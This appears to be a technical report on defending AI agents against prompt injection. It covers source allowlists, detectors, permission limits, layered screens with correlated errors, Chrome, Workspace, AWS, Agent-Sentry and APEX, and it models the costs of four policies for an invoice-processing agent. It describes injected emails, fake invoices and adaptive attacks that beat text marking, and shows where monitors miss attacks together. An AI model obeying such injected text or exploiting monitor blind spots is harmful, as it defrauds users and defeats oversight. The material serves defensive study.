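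Many labels, including the warnings in Claude Code's auto mode, work only if the model heeds them. Google (2026) advises developers of browser agents to use such labels for untrusted tool output, either by marking it with delimiters or, when the risk is high, by converting it to Base64. Base64 makes the text about a third longer but prevents an attacker from imitating the closing delimiter. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat text marking more than 95% of the time.

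A program can enforce the label instead. After the assistant reads an email from an unlisted sender, the program could let it search the order database and draft a reply, but require a person's approval before it pays or sends anything. The restriction has to last for the rest of the session, because the email stays in the context and can influence every later step. If 10% of items come from unlisted sources, a task that reads 20 items has an 88% chance of including at least one. Most long tasks would end with reduced permissions, unless a separate model read the text from unlisted sources and passed only typed values to the assistant.

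Google's Chrome browser combines a list, a detector and enforced limits. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that makes a new list of sites for each task. Some of these sites are read-only for the agent, while on others it may also click and type. A separate check that never receives web content determines whether a new site is relevant enough to add. Chrome also prevents the model from receiving content embedded from unrelated sites, such as advertisements.

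A classifier checks every page for injections. It runs at the same time as the model that plans the agent's next step, so it does not keep hostile text out of the context. If it flags a page, Chrome blocks actions based on that page. Unlike the full design, the first version of the site list tracked only the sites on which the agent could act.

An allowlist written for each task could help with research, where nobody can name the useful sites in advance. But checking whether a site is relevant to the task is a weaker test than approving it, because a malicious page can also be relevant.

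### When layers fail together

If two screens miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and their errors are independent, they both miss a share *p*₁*p*₂. Two screens that each miss 10% would together miss only 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.5, the same two screens would miss 5.5%. With ρ at 1, they would miss 10%, so the second would add nothing.

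Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for screens that check an agent's actions. The test included 560 actions that the screens should have blocked. One screen was a set of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table compares two pairs:

| Pair | Missed by each | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
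| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Text patterns and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The judges' errors correlated at about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies did not help much, because a DeepSeek model tended to miss the same actions as models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers,

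*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share that all the layers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the patterns and one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. These ranges count a referral to a person as a miss.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern screen's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Adding the original patterns to three judges caught about 22 more actions on average, while adding a fourth judge caught five or six more.

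Each layer needs to be effective as well as independent. The pattern screen missed 53% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and other areas its rules were not written for. Every screen missed most of the risky commands in another team's collection, and there the patterns and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

Yang's study supports pairing a source list with a detector, but only by analogy, because it tested actions rather than incoming text. A list checks the sender and a detector checks the wording, so their mistakes on ordinary attacks should be largely unrelated. But a skilled attacker who has taken over a supplier's mailbox passes the list and can copy old invoices to pass the detector. Yang did not test attackers who adapt, and warns against relying on the results for protection from them.

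Referrals to a person can also make a layer look stronger than it is. One judge, GPT-5.5, referred 47 of the 560 actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. A company that holds suspicious emails for review should therefore count an email as stopped only if its clerk blocks it.

False alarms combine differently, because an error by any layer can block a harmless item. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven defences against jailbreaks. Combining the defences' separate results predicted a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the rate for the assembled system was 83%. The same method also underestimated how many attacks got through. Layers can affect one another, for example when one rewrites the text that the next one reads, so a company has to test them together.

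### Google Workspace and AWS

Google's defences for Gemini in Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, combine several kinds of detection with fixed limits on actions. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that remove hostile emails and files before Gemini answers, reminders to the model to stay on the user's task, and requests for confirmation before risky actions. According to a Google help page, Gemini may warn the user, leave out the malicious part of the content, or refuse to use any of it.

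*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google updates these layers. A central policy engine holds fixed rules, such as which tools may follow one another and which web addresses Gemini must clean or remove. Engineers can quickly change a rule or block a text pattern while they generate variants of a new attack and retrain the classifiers.

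Google measures each improvement by running simulated attacks with and without it. This shows how much a layer adds to the others, which the layer's accuracy alone would not show. Neither of Google's posts gives detection or false-positive rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much each layer contributes. The posts do not describe an allowlist of senders. Such a list would make little sense for a general email service, because its users need to hear from strangers.

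AWS comes closer to using a list and a detector in sequence, since it advises using approved sources but does not exempt them from scanning. The scanner can either block items or only return confidence scores. AWS recommends blocking suspected prompt attacks even at low confidence. That would catch more attacks but also refuse more harmless text, and AWS warns in the same guidance that teams weaken or disable badly defined filters because of false positives. A developer could instead use the confidence scores for labelled admission, refusing text with a high score and reducing the agent's permissions after it reads text with a moderate one.

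### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) combines learned patterns, an allowlist and a model judge, but it screens tool calls rather than incoming content. It learns what an agent normally does from records of earlier runs, including attacks.

When the agent proposes an action, a classifier examines the order of the agent's tool calls and the source of each value, such as the user's request or a stranger's email. It allows the action, blocks it or marks it as uncertain. For uncertain actions, a program checks sensitive values, such as account numbers and recipients, against values from earlier harmless runs. If the action is still uncertain, a language model compares it with the user's request.

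The judge can resolve cases that a list of values cannot. In one example, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but an injection tries to send a message to someone the user sometimes wants to email. A list must either always allow that person's address or always block it. The judge can block this message because the user didn't ask for it.

The main version uses a trained classifier, and a simpler one uses rules. Sequeira and Iqbal tested them on their own benchmark and on AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

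| Test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own benchmark, new runs, trained classifier | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, new runs, rules | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same runs used to build the rules | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, rules built only from own benchmark | 95.0% | 79.1% |
| Own benchmark, judge alone | 95.4% | 98.0% |

The 94.3% and 95.1% in the paper's abstract overstate how well the system would handle new tasks, because its rules and allowlist came from the same runs used to test it. When the rules came from a different benchmark, the system blocked about a fifth of harmless runs.

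Once the classifier allows an action, nothing checks it again, so the three layers do not multiply their protection. The classifier decided 96.1% of actions, the judge 3.1%, and the allowlist 0.8%. The judge did nearly as well on its own, though only with a carefully tuned prompt, so the main benefit of combining them is speed. The full system added an average of 0.07 seconds to each run, compared with 2.4 seconds when the judge checked every action.

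Abbasi and colleagues calculated that attacks made up 38.7% of the runs in the system's own benchmark. If only 2% of runs contained successful attacks, about 35% of the runs the system blocked would be real attacks, even at its best error rates. Sequeira and Iqbal also acknowledge that the judge would not reliably stop a realistic fake invoice containing the attacker's account number.

### Four policies for the invoice assistant

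The company could admit everything, use only a detector, use only a source list, or combine them. Under the combined policy, the detector checks items from listed sources, and typed extraction handles everything else. The comparison rests on the following assumptions, none of which comes from a real company:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Daily items | 10,000, of which 4,000 are useful |
| Items from listed sources | 9,000 a day, of which 3,900 are useful |
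| Attacks | 8 per million items, or 29 a year |
| Attacks from listed sources | 20% |
| Detector | Catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items, whatever their source |
| Typed extraction | Works for 70 of the 100 useful unlisted items and sends 100 items a day to a person, including the other 30 |
| Person | Checks every refused or flagged item, apart from unlisted items that extraction handles, and releases only the useful ones |
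| Cost of a check | $0.50, or 30 seconds at $60 an hour |
| Loss from an attack | $1,760 if its text enters, and nothing if only typed values enter |

Two of the inputs are based partly on measurements. Of the injections that Khodayari and Acharya confirmed in the web archive, 19.4% came from someone other than the site's operator, which suggests a rough figure for attacks through honest listed sites. The 90% detection rate lies between the 82% and 100% that Liu measured for the best detector on two agent benchmarks. The loss is 2% of an $88,000 invoice, on the assumption that the agent or a clerk would stop 98% of such frauds anyway.

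| Policy | Attacks admitted a year | Attacks admitted a year at 1 in 10,000 | Useful items refused a day | Items needing a person a day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Admit everything | 29 | 365 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector only | 2.9 | 37 | 40 | 100 |
| Source list only | 5.8 | 73 | 100 | 1,000 |
| List, detector and typed extraction | 0.6 | 7.3 | 69 | 190 |

Raising the base rate to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the attacks admitted by 12.5 under every policy, so it does not change their order in any column. It does change which policy costs least overall:

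| Policy | Yearly cost at 8 per million | Yearly cost at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Admit everything | $51,000 | $642,000 |
| Detector only | $23,000 | $82,000 |
| Source list only | $193,000 | $311,000 |
| List, detector and typed extraction | $36,000 | $48,000 |

At the lower attack rate, the detector alone is cheapest, because the combination requires 90 more checks a day to stop about two more attacks a year. The combination becomes cheaper once attacks exceed about 32 per million items. The source list alone is the most expensive policy at the lower rate. At the higher rate it is cheaper than admitting everything, but it is still a poor choice because someone has to check 1,000 refused items a day. Exempting listed sources from scanning would cost about $16,000 at the lower rate and about $182,000 at the higher one.

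Attackers who adapt change the ranking of the options even when attacks are rare. If the detector caught only 10% of attacks, using it alone would admit 26 attacks a year and cost about $65,000, more than admitting everything would. The combination would admit about five and cost $44,000, because the allowlist and the typed fields work without recognising an attack's wording.

The clerk's attention matters nearly as much. If the clerk mistakenly released half of the attacks the detector flagged, the detector-only policy would admit 16 attacks a year instead of three. The combination also depends on typed values doing little harm. At the higher base rate, 292 attacks a year would arrive from unlisted sources. The combination would remain cheaper than the detector alone only if those attacks cost less than about $120 each on average.

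### Payments, coding and research

A payments agent with fixed suppliers should use the strictest combination, because it needs few sources and one mistake can lose money permanently. The program should accept invoices only from listed suppliers, reduce those invoices to typed fields, and take bank details from the register. An anomaly detector can then flag unusual amounts, which would help if someone had taken over a supplier's mailbox. A new supplier has to wait for a person to approve it, but someone should verify its bank details before the first payment anyway.

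Labelled admission suits a coding agent better. Manuals and approved tools can go on an allowlist, but the agent also has to read error reports from strangers. When Jacob and colleagues reduced these reports to typed fields, their agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Agent-Sentry also did worse on this kind of work, allowing 91.8% of harmless runs by its GitHub agent, compared with at least 97% for five of the other six agents. Sequeira and Iqbal attribute the difference to legitimate actions that use values from text written by outsiders. A developer could let the agent read the full report and edit a separate copy of the code, but deny it passwords and network access until someone has reviewed the changes.

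An open-web research agent should rely on a detector that drops only flagged pages, because even a long allowlist would exclude many pages it needs. To limit the damage from injections the detector misses, the agent should have no private data and no ability to send messages or make purchases. *APEX* (2026) argues more generally for controlling actions instead of refusing untrusted text, since a summary of a web page has to depend on the page. Its system uses the user's request to determine which actions and sources are permitted, then checks each action before it takes effect. Attacks on the system succeeded 0% of the time on five benchmarks and 0.56% of the time on a sixth.

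APEX does not cover harm from content the user has authorised the agent to use. For a research agent, that includes a false claim on a page it was supposed to read. Requiring a second source for important claims would help, provided the two sources did not copy the claim from the same place.
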